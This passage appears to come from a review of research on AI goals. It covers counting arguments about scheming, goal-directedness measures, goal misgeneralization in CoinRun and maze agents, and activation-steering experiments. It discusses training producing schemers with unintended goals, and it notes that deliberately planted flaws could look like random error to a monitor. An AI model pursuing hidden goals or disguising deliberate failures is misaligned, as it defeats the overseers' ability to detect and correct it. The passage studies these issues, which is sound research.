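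Some people who hold this view use it to dispute the argument that training will probably produce schemers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. That argument assumes that training selects one of many possible goals, which then produces the behaviour. If goals only summarize behaviour, one should count behaviours instead. But far more behaviours fit the training data and fail everywhere else than fit it and generalize, so the same kind of count would wrongly predict that networks never generalize. Several commenters replied that a proper count gives simpler possibilities more weight. Such a count does predict generalization, but in their view it still favours goals that nobody intended.

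Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might not matter much even if a network had one. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but "minimize lawsuits" may describe it badly. When *N* is small, the plan depends largely on what the language model tends to propose. When *N* is very large, the search finds plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to find blackmail or hacking, because the classifier was trained on past hospital plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give such plans extreme scores.

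The example shows that a component's name is a poor guide to what the system will do, but not that the component is irrelevant. If an engineer swapped in a classifier that estimates cost, the same system would start to choose plans that the new classifier rates as cheap. The safety score therefore works as a goal representation, although its content is "whatever this classifier rates as safe" and not "few lawsuits". Someone who knew about the safety classifier might even have predicted the endless cleaning, which nobody could have predicted from the hospital's past operations.

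Another of Belrose and Pope's arguments concerns a frog that snaps at flies, an example from Fodor. Most small black dots in a frog's surroundings are flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, and natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who concluded that the frog has no exactly defined aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet, which is easier than giving them an exact aim, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training.

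But if someone flicks black pellets past the frog, whether it snaps at them depends on how its eyes and brain pick out prey. We can usefully ask what the frog will do, even if it may be pointless to argue about whether a frog that swallows pellets was "really" after flies or dots. Its past behaviour with flies isn't enough to answer that question, because the mechanism that picks out prey can be quite definite even when the frog's aim is vague.

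The same difficulty arises for AI systems, whose behaviour in a new situation must have a cause that their behaviour in training may not reveal. The three agents on the coin grid differed internally all along, but their moves in training did not show it. Belrose and Pope see reductionism's ability to turn questions about goals into questions about behaviour in the training data as a strength. They also admit that it leaves open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, which is the main question for anyone worried about misaligned goals. Arghal and colleagues add that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a system with a different objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

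However, one commenter points out that the CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin once its designers randomized the coin's position in a couple of percent of training levels. Many strange policies would also have fitted those levels, yet training found the intended one. Ordinary training may therefore generalize well from small amounts of the right data, though here the designers already knew which situation to add.

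Belrose and Pope also argue, more abstractly, that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation. Philosophers generally take this kind of dependence as a sign that behaviour is more basic than the goal. Belrose and Pope concede that the argument isn't conclusive, and a thermostat shows why. Its target temperature cannot change without changing what it would do in some room, but the target still helps cause it to switch the heating on.

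### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

If a goal is a description that predicts behaviour, observers need a way to measure how well it predicts. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure based on Dennett's idea. It starts from a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. For every level of success an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond how successful it is. They then measure how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's choices than blind guessing does.

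In the settings where they compute it, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(*d*|*s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. The sum runs over the agent's choices, *d* is the option it takes in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the agent actually does. The prediction π_β comes from an imaginary agent that pursues the utility function with reliability β. At β = 0 this imaginary agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more consistently.

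Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one choice. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so the imaginary mouse goes to the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

Suppose the real mouse takes the cheese branch 90% of the time. The best prediction is also 90%, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln ½ = −0.693 for random guessing. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms). If the imaginary mouse took the cheese branch 99% of the time, the score would fall to 0.22 nats, because the prediction would give only 1% probability to mistakes the real mouse makes 10% of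 the time.

The score measures how strongly the mouse's choices favour the cheese explanation over chance. A mouse that goes to the cheese in nine trials out of ten scores 0.37, and the cheese explanation makes that ten-trial record about 40 times as probable as chance does. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues calculate 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative, though they suggest adding a minus sign in such cases.

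The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. An agent scores zero if its choices cannot affect the utility. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, since a longer task provides more evidence.

When the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure uses whichever one in a chosen set best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where the agent must reach a goal and avoid a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it off course. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the actual reward fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that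 rewarded only those squares predicted it very well. The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one its designers rewarded.

They also prove that an intermediate step can look like the final aim. Suppose a mouse's choices today affect next week's meals only through how much food it stores tomorrow. The mouse will score at least as high for some utility function over tomorrow's store as for any utility function over next week's meals. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but the observer can't tell from a high score for the store whether the mouse values the store itself or only the meals.

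### Separating effort from ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might pick the right branch only 60% of the time. It would score 0.02 nats, however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to avoid penalizing an agent for lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

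In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but actually averages 16.2. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

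To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues also tested it on each part of a task separately. They recorded its errors when it only had to estimate one block's height, then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. In other tasks, the goal was two towers as close in height as possible. In some of these, the model had to build the towers itself, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text.

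They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap between its ability and its performance, but did not close it. More able models were also not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement.

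The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. That may be so, but a single habit could produce the same order. As they point out, developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model with a strong tendency to finish early would score low on all these tasks. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean that the model pursues that goal weakly or that it also pursues another. The score also depends on the assumption that models use more of their ability on the short subtasks than on the full task. If a model uses little of its ability on both, its estimated ability will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high.

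### Many goals for one policy

To use any of these measures, researchers must first choose which goals to consider. Without some restriction, almost any behaviour fits some goal perfectly, because for any fixed policy there is a utility function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by defining utility over outcomes, excluding the agent's own actions. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

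The score still depends heavily on the choice of outcomes. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for cheese, but it scores 0.69, the maximum, for being at the left end of the corridor. An experimenter who recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese would find no sign of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a system may be goal-directed even if an experiment produces no evidence of it. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them into different surroundings.

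Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problem is more fundamental. If there is no cheese in the mouse's grid, searching is no more successful than wandering, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every route then leads to the black hole, so even random movement counts as optimal for a mouse that wants to reach it. They allow that the rule about choices with no effect might cover this case, but say that it depends on how one models the mouse's options.

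A score of zero seems right in both cases if it means that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence. It would be wrong as a description of the mouse, which doesn't stop wanting cheese when it enters an empty grid. Even there, something in its brain determines what it would do if there were cheese. This is awkward for the view that goals exist only in behaviour, unless "behaviour" includes everything the mouse would do in situations it never meets.

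They also raise the problem of granularity, or how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food or just relief from hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Fodor's frog poses the same problem, though there are fewer things it might be aiming at. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but can always add another condition that no test has covered.

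Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well a system fits the framework used to model it, not a property of the system alone. This is a convincing reason not to quote a score without its assumptions. But two people who agree on the outcomes, the surroundings and the utility functions will calculate the same score for the same policy. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it easily once they have chosen one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions.

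Rajcic and Søgaard are just as doubtful about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so there is no common pattern to find. However, if the two tasks require different answers, one could identify a network's task by running it on examples of both. The weights would then contain the information in a form that these probes could not read. The networks also only sorted points into classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that act to bring about an outcome.

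Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study which found that the brains of mice tracked progress through a task, and they infer that a mouse need not explicitly represent a goal in order to reach it. If a network worked like this, a search for an explicit representation of its goal could fail even though the network had internal states that guided it to that goal.

### What behaviour can reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour under very favourable conditions. They assume that the agent has a model of the world, always takes the action that is best according to that model, and correctly predicts what each action will do in the training environment. The observer has seen the results of every action there and knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Even so, the observer may still be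 unable to predict the agent's choices in a new situation.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to improve patients' health. There are five equally common kinds of patient. Two have blood pressure at level 1, and the other three at level 0. Treatment 1 helps both kinds at level 1, while treatment 0 helps only one of them. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Nobody has seen how the three kinds normally at level 0 would respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is at level 1.

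Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that match all the training observations. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. An AI that believes the first model will choose treatment 1 and an AI that believes the second will choose treatment 0, even though the two have behaved identically so far.

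The general result compares the worst case for one action with the best case for another. Treatment 1 is certain to help the 40% of patients it already helps at level 1. Treatment 0 might help as many as 80%, the 20% it already helps at level 1 plus all 60% whose response is unknown. Since this is more than 40%, the observer cannot rule out the AI choosing treatment 0. If 90% of training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would be certain to help 90% and treatment 0 could help at most 55%. The observer could then rule out treatment 0. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to situations that resemble common ones in the observed data. Observing the agent in several different environments can narrow the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something will change, and not how, cannot rule out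 any action.

The two medical AIs in this example have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs. A surprising choice in a new situation is therefore not enough to show that a system has the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin might be aiming for the end of the level, or it might be aiming for the coin and have something like a belief that the coin is at the end. A researcher would have to vary the agent's information about where the coin is, or examine its internals, to tell which.

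If the observer isn't sure what the agent wants, more preferences are consistent with its behaviour. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of cases where a patient is healthy by that measure. The observer can still limit what the AI's preferences might be, but less tightly. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, behaviour doesn't limit the AI's possible preferences at all. These results apply whatever the agent is made of, as long as some model of the world describes how it behaves. They are therefore a problem for a purely behavioural account too, because two systems with the same record of behaviour can still differ in what they would do next.

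### When errors are inconsistent

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its average answer is nearly right but individual attempts go wrong.

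They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. In every setting, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Part of the reason could be that models reason longer about harder questions. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts with longer and shorter reasoning at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors were considerably more incoherent when the reasoning was longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

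The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as incoherent or became more so, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

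The measure calls for some caution because it would count rare but purposeful misbehaviour as almost entirely incoherent. In the software tasks, a program either passes or fails each test. If a model fails a given test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*, whatever the reason for the failures. A model that deliberately planted the same flaw in one attempt out of ten would have an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, the same as a model that made random slips equally often.

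The same arithmetic could explain part of the trend on hard questions. Error fell fastest on those questions as models grew, and a model's incoherence rises automatically when it goes from always failing to sometimes failing. The arithmetic does not explain the difference between long and short reasoning, since accuracy was similar in both groups. That difference is the study's strongest evidence that longer reasoning goes with less consistent failure.

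Hägele and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, so their method doesn't extend easily to open-ended goals, and they did not investigate what inside the models causes the inconsistency. They also believe that the training objectives for their tasks were reasonably well specified, and they expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. A science quiz gives a model little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal, so the results are better evidence of how models fail at tasks they were trained to do well than of how they would behave with a goal of their own.

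We would expect inconsistent errors from a bundle of heuristics, but a single goal variable can also produce them. In a bundle, a slight difference in wording or an early random choice could activate different rules, and a longer chain of reasoning gives this more chances to happen. If the planner on the coin grid sometimes misread the coin's position, it would walk to a different wrong square each time, and most of its error could be variance. The table agent has no goal variable, yet it goes to (7,3) every time the coin is elsewhere, so its error on any one grid is pure bias.

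An experiment by Hägele and colleagues supports this point. They trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure whose one clear objective is to reach the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the transformers got larger, they came closer to the lowest point on average, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was inconsistent. The researchers interpret this to mean that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

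## Experiments on maze-solving agents

An agent that runs past its reward may have the wrong goal or a wrong belief, and it is often impossible to tell which from its behaviour. Several researchers have therefore studied the internals of small agents in environments they could fully control. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed were the first goal representations found in a trained policy network.

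The experiments used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory. At every step, it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region of squares in the top-right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger with the idea behind this kind of test.

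### Cheese or corner

When Mini and colleagues put the cheese outside the training region, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes, to the top-right corner in others, and sometimes to neither. To find out whether the choice was predictable, they looked at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, which they call the decision square. They collected 5,239 such mazes with a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

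A statistical model predicted whether the mouse would go for the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances in each maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances grew.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three features, and without it the model's accuracy fell to 75.9%. A single planner that valued both the cheese and the corner and preferred to arrive sooner might also choose by distance, but it would count steps and ignore straight lines, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. *Understanding and controlling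 a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier post by the same team, describes a maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another maze, it ignores cheese that is only two squares off its route but farther from the corner.

The evidence on the other straight-line distance, from the decision square to the cheese, is weaker. This was the distance the team had originally planned to test. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, expected from shard theory that cheese that was close by in the image would activate a drive towards it, even if the path there was long. Leaving this distance out reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a smaller check on 13 networks whose training regions had different sizes, its estimated effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

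A comment on the earlier post points out that a pull towards the corner would not have earned full reward in training, because the cheese could be anywhere in the region around it. The mouse had to reach that region and then find the cheese. Two drives, one for each step, could have earned the reward together, but they would pull the mouse towards different places once the cheese was outside the region.

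### Eleven maps of the cheese

This kind of network processes a picture in channels, which are grids of activations that roughly line up with the picture. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 of these channels in which the pattern of activations moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

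To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect this choice mainly through the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information about the maze.

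Across every free square in 30 mazes, patching changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when it was the same, so more than two thirds of the change occurred even when the location matched. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have selected channels with a large effect on the mouse's moves in general. The average also counts all squares equally, including those in corridors, where the mouse has only one sensible way to go, so a changed decision at one fork barely affects it.

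Next, the researchers overwrote activations. Setting one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else, but it didn't work for many squares. To measure success, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves along the direct route to each square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this came to 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every move on a ten-step route had these probabilities, the mouse's chance of walking it without a wrong move would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

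Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant because 11 channels encode the cheese's location, and setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese. The network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too, since real cheese influenced the mouse more than edits to all 11 channels did. The representations are retargetable because editing them sends the mouse somewhere new. A single edit can do this despite the redundancy, probably because one very large value outweighs the ordinary values in the other channels.

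"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" uses "distributed" to mean that information about the cheese's location is spread over many channels. The code may not be distributed in the stricter sense, where each neuron also helps to store other quantities. Within channel 55, each activation corresponds to one part of the maze, and a high value means that the cheese is there. This is close to a localized code, repeated in other channels.

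Retargeting succeeded less often as the target moved away from the direct route between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner, whereas a planner with a single target variable would go to the new target wherever it was. In the comments on the earlier post, a team member guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time.

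The results look more like those for the rule agent on the coin grid, which an experimenter could steer only to squares beside its usual route. The mouse is much more capable, since it will leave its route and take several turns to reach cheese. But both agents have a usual destination, and the object they are supposed to seek affects them mainly when it is close to their path. The network also ignores real cheese in some mazes, so even a perfect edit of the cheese's location would not have given complete control of the mouse.

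### Belief or desire

One commenter on the earlier post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation. It might only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. In that case, the edit made that belief false and left the mouse's desire for cheese unchanged.

Another experiment by the team supports this objection. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, took the difference, and subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. Random numbers of similar size made it behave somewhat incoherently, so the effect depended on this particular vector. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese any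 more than before.

Both limits make sense if subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location from the network. If subtraction instead weakened the network's tendency to move toward cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding the vector should strengthen that tendency. But if the vector only affects whether the network detects cheese in a particular place, adding it changes little because the network already detects the cheese there. This explanation is incomplete, though, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector had a different effect from removing the cheese.

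The team replied to the commenter that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally wherever the cheese is, and that the channels belong to this part whether or not one also calls them beliefs. The team added that different channels seem to draw the mouse under slightly different conditions. Overwriting channel 88 has much the same effect as overwriting channel 55, but overwriting channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. This is some evidence that the channels aren't 11 identical copies of one belief. It doesn't show that they encode a desire, because a network could also register the cheese more strongly in some places than in others.

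In a simple system, changing a belief may be indistinguishable from changing a goal. If someone adds two degrees to a thermostat's temperature reading, the room ends up two degrees cooler, exactly as if they had lowered the target by two degrees. The difference becomes important in more capable systems. The commenter argued that an experimenter can send a mouse somewhere by making it believe cheese is there, but that no change of belief would reliably make a capable agent put red balls in a blue basket. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not give that kind of control.

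Testing whether an edit changed an agent's beliefs or its desires requires an agent that can seek different things in the same scene. Suppose an agent sees a purple key and a blue key and is heading for the purple one, but goes to the blue one after an experimenter edits some of its activations. The experimenter then swaps the keys and applies the same edit. If the edit created a false belief that the purple key was in the blue key's old place, the agent will go to that place. If the edit changed which key the agent seeks, it will go to the blue key's new position.

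Researchers could not run this test on the cheese network, because cheese was its only source of reward. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* describes more suitable training, in which the agent gets the most reward for picking up a purple key for a while, then a blue one, then a purple one again. Every level contains exactly one key of each color. A researcher could show the network the same picture after a purple period and after a blue one. Activations that encode only the keys' positions should be much the same both times, so those that differ would be candidates for representing the desire. However, the change might be only in the weights, leaving nothing in the activations for an experimenter to overwrite.

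*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* gives indirect evidence on the cheese network from mazes without walls. Probes detected whether cheese was present from every layer, with perfect accuracy in most layers and 90% accuracy at the layer that produces the moves. Yet the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was nearby. In the early layers, the cheese's effect on the activations barely depended on where the mouse was. In a layer near the end, the effect was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

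This suggests that the first half of the network detects the cheese and that later layers determine how much it affects the mouse's moves. If so, the 11 channels are closer to a belief, and the desire is in how later layers use them. The evidence is limited, because the mouse never trained in empty mazes and the presence of cheese is easy to read from the picture. A commenter on the original work proposed a more direct way to find the boundary between these stages, by subtracting the cheese vector at one layer after another. Subtraction should hide the cheese while the network is still interpreting the picture, and where it stops working, the network has presumably begun to choose its moves.

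### The pull of the corner

The cheese channels do not explain why the mouse goes to the corner. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) describes a maze network that consistently moved towards the top right even without an explicit goal. In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner looked inside the cheese network for something that produces this tendency.

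Grietzer had observed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when a path leads to the extreme corner. Turner recorded the activations for a maze, added such a path, recorded them again, and took the difference as a "top-right vector". In some mazes where the mouse normally stopped in a dead end short of the corner, adding this vector to the activations sent it the whole way. The vector from one maze often worked in another, though vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

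Mini and colleagues suspect that the network represents the corner's priority, and that the top-right vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, but subtraction had almost no effect, and Turner writes that he doesn't know why. Possibly the vector makes the network represent an open path in the top right, whether or not one exists. In a maze without that path, there would be nothing to subtract, just as adding the cheese vector does little when the cheese is already visible. The top-right vector would then change something like a belief about the maze, and the attraction to the corner would come from elsewhere.

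None of these studies found channels that store the corner as a destination, and there may not be any. The corner was the right place to go in every training maze, so fixed tendencies to move up and right would have been enough without a stored target. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports that in an empty maze the mouse had no clear preferred direction in the middle and favoured the top right only near the edges and corners. An agent aiming for a stored corner should have headed there from the middle too.

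The team had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first treated mazes where the mouse ended up elsewhere as exceptions. They later concluded that its goals were "richer" than these two. That may be right, but a network with crude directional tendencies and no further goals would also send the mouse to odd places.

### Keys in a fixed order

A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied an agent with several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of the thesis, describes a maze game in which the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and the agent then takes a gem. The agent completed the game almost perfectly. Its network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese network.

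The researcher first looked for channels that tracked particular keys, as channel 55 tracks cheese. In a T-shaped maze, the agent walked the same path with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end. The same channels responded in every case, but at different levels. During the walk, a channel's activations rose and fell in almost the same way for one object as for another, with average correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next. According to the summary, the level of activation encodes the target.

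That experiment alone does not establish this, because swapping the object changes the image as well as the target, so the channels might just register what is in view. The same problem affects the study's probes, which identified the agent's current target with up to 99.3% accuracy. The order of the keys is fixed, so the next target can be worked out from which keys are left.

In a further experiment, the agent stood at the centre of a cross, with a different object in each arm and no locks, so it could have gone straight to the gem. It went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. The researcher then added a constant to every activation in one layer. With an offset of +4.8, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of trials, and with −5.8 it went for the red key in 52%. It could still navigate. In an earlier layer, an offset of only +0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials. The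 researcher had no good way to predict which offset would lead to which object.

The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the activations around that key's location rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising every activation therefore makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. This explains the switch to green but not the switch to red when the activations are lowered, which the researcher finds puzzling.

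If the explanation is right, the offset changes something like the agent's belief about how far the game has progressed, and that belief determines its target. The cross experiment also leaves open the simpler possibility that the offset favours the green key's arm rather than the key itself. The objects' positions varied within the arms, but if each key was always in the same arm, the two effects would look the same. Swapping the keys between the arms would settle this.

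The study did swap the objects in its clamping experiment, which held activations at a fixed value. When the researcher held the activations for three arms of the cross at zero, the agent always went into the remaining arm, whichever objects the arms contained. The clamped activations therefore represent where to go rather than what to fetch. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by as much as 25%, which suggests less redundancy than in the cheese network.

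To test whether the channels mixed features that belonged to separate keys, the researcher also trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders preserved the agent's performance almost completely, but the researcher found no features specific to one target. A single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on how strongly the researcher activated it. This supports the idea of shared channels, although another method might have separated the targets.

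Most of the successful edits to single channels and single features used activation values above the 99.9th percentile, so they may have relied on parts of the network that have no role in ordinary play. Clamping to zero is better evidence because zero is a normal value. All the results come from one game and one small network, and most come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The overall pattern of negative regions appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed.

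### One target or several

The cheese network has channels for one object and represents its position in them. The key network uses one set of channels for all its objects and varies the level of those channels. The summary of the Cape Town thesis suggests that agents with one goal and agents with several may represent goals differently. This is plausible because the cheese network only had to locate its object, while the key network also had to determine which object came next. But the two networks also differ in depth, game and amount of training, so this comparison cannot show that the number of goals caused the difference.

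The 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on cheese allow a different, better-controlled comparison, because their walls varied in the same way and only the size of the region where cheese could appear differed. Turner reports that the network never went out of its way for cheese when the region was a single square, rarely did when it was two by two squares, and regularly did when it was larger. This fits the idea that a network learns to represent its target when the target's location varies, and that varying the walls alone is not enough.

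Training an agent on more targets does not always give it a goal variable that someone can edit. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* examines an agent in Craftax, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, which rewards it for many achievements. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which item it would gather or make next, but probes on its raw observations did just as well. Steering with vectors from the activation probes did not make the agent pursue other goals.

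Changing the agent's weights changed what it pursued. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent usually pursued both. The researcher interprets these weights as "goal-specific reflexes" that training can strengthen separately. They resemble the rules of the rule agent, which were also stored in weights. The agent may still have a goal variable in a form that these simple probes could not read.

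Of the three agents, the Craftax agent best fits the description of a heuristic bundle. The cheese network is also a bundle, but one of its drives uses an internal map that an experimenter can partly redirect. The key network comes closest to having a single goal variable, since one shift in activation level changed which object it chose and left its ability to navigate largely intact. But the shift could only select among objects the agent already knew how to seek. None of the three supports the view that goals exist only in behaviour, because researchers changed what each agent pursued by editing something specific inside it.

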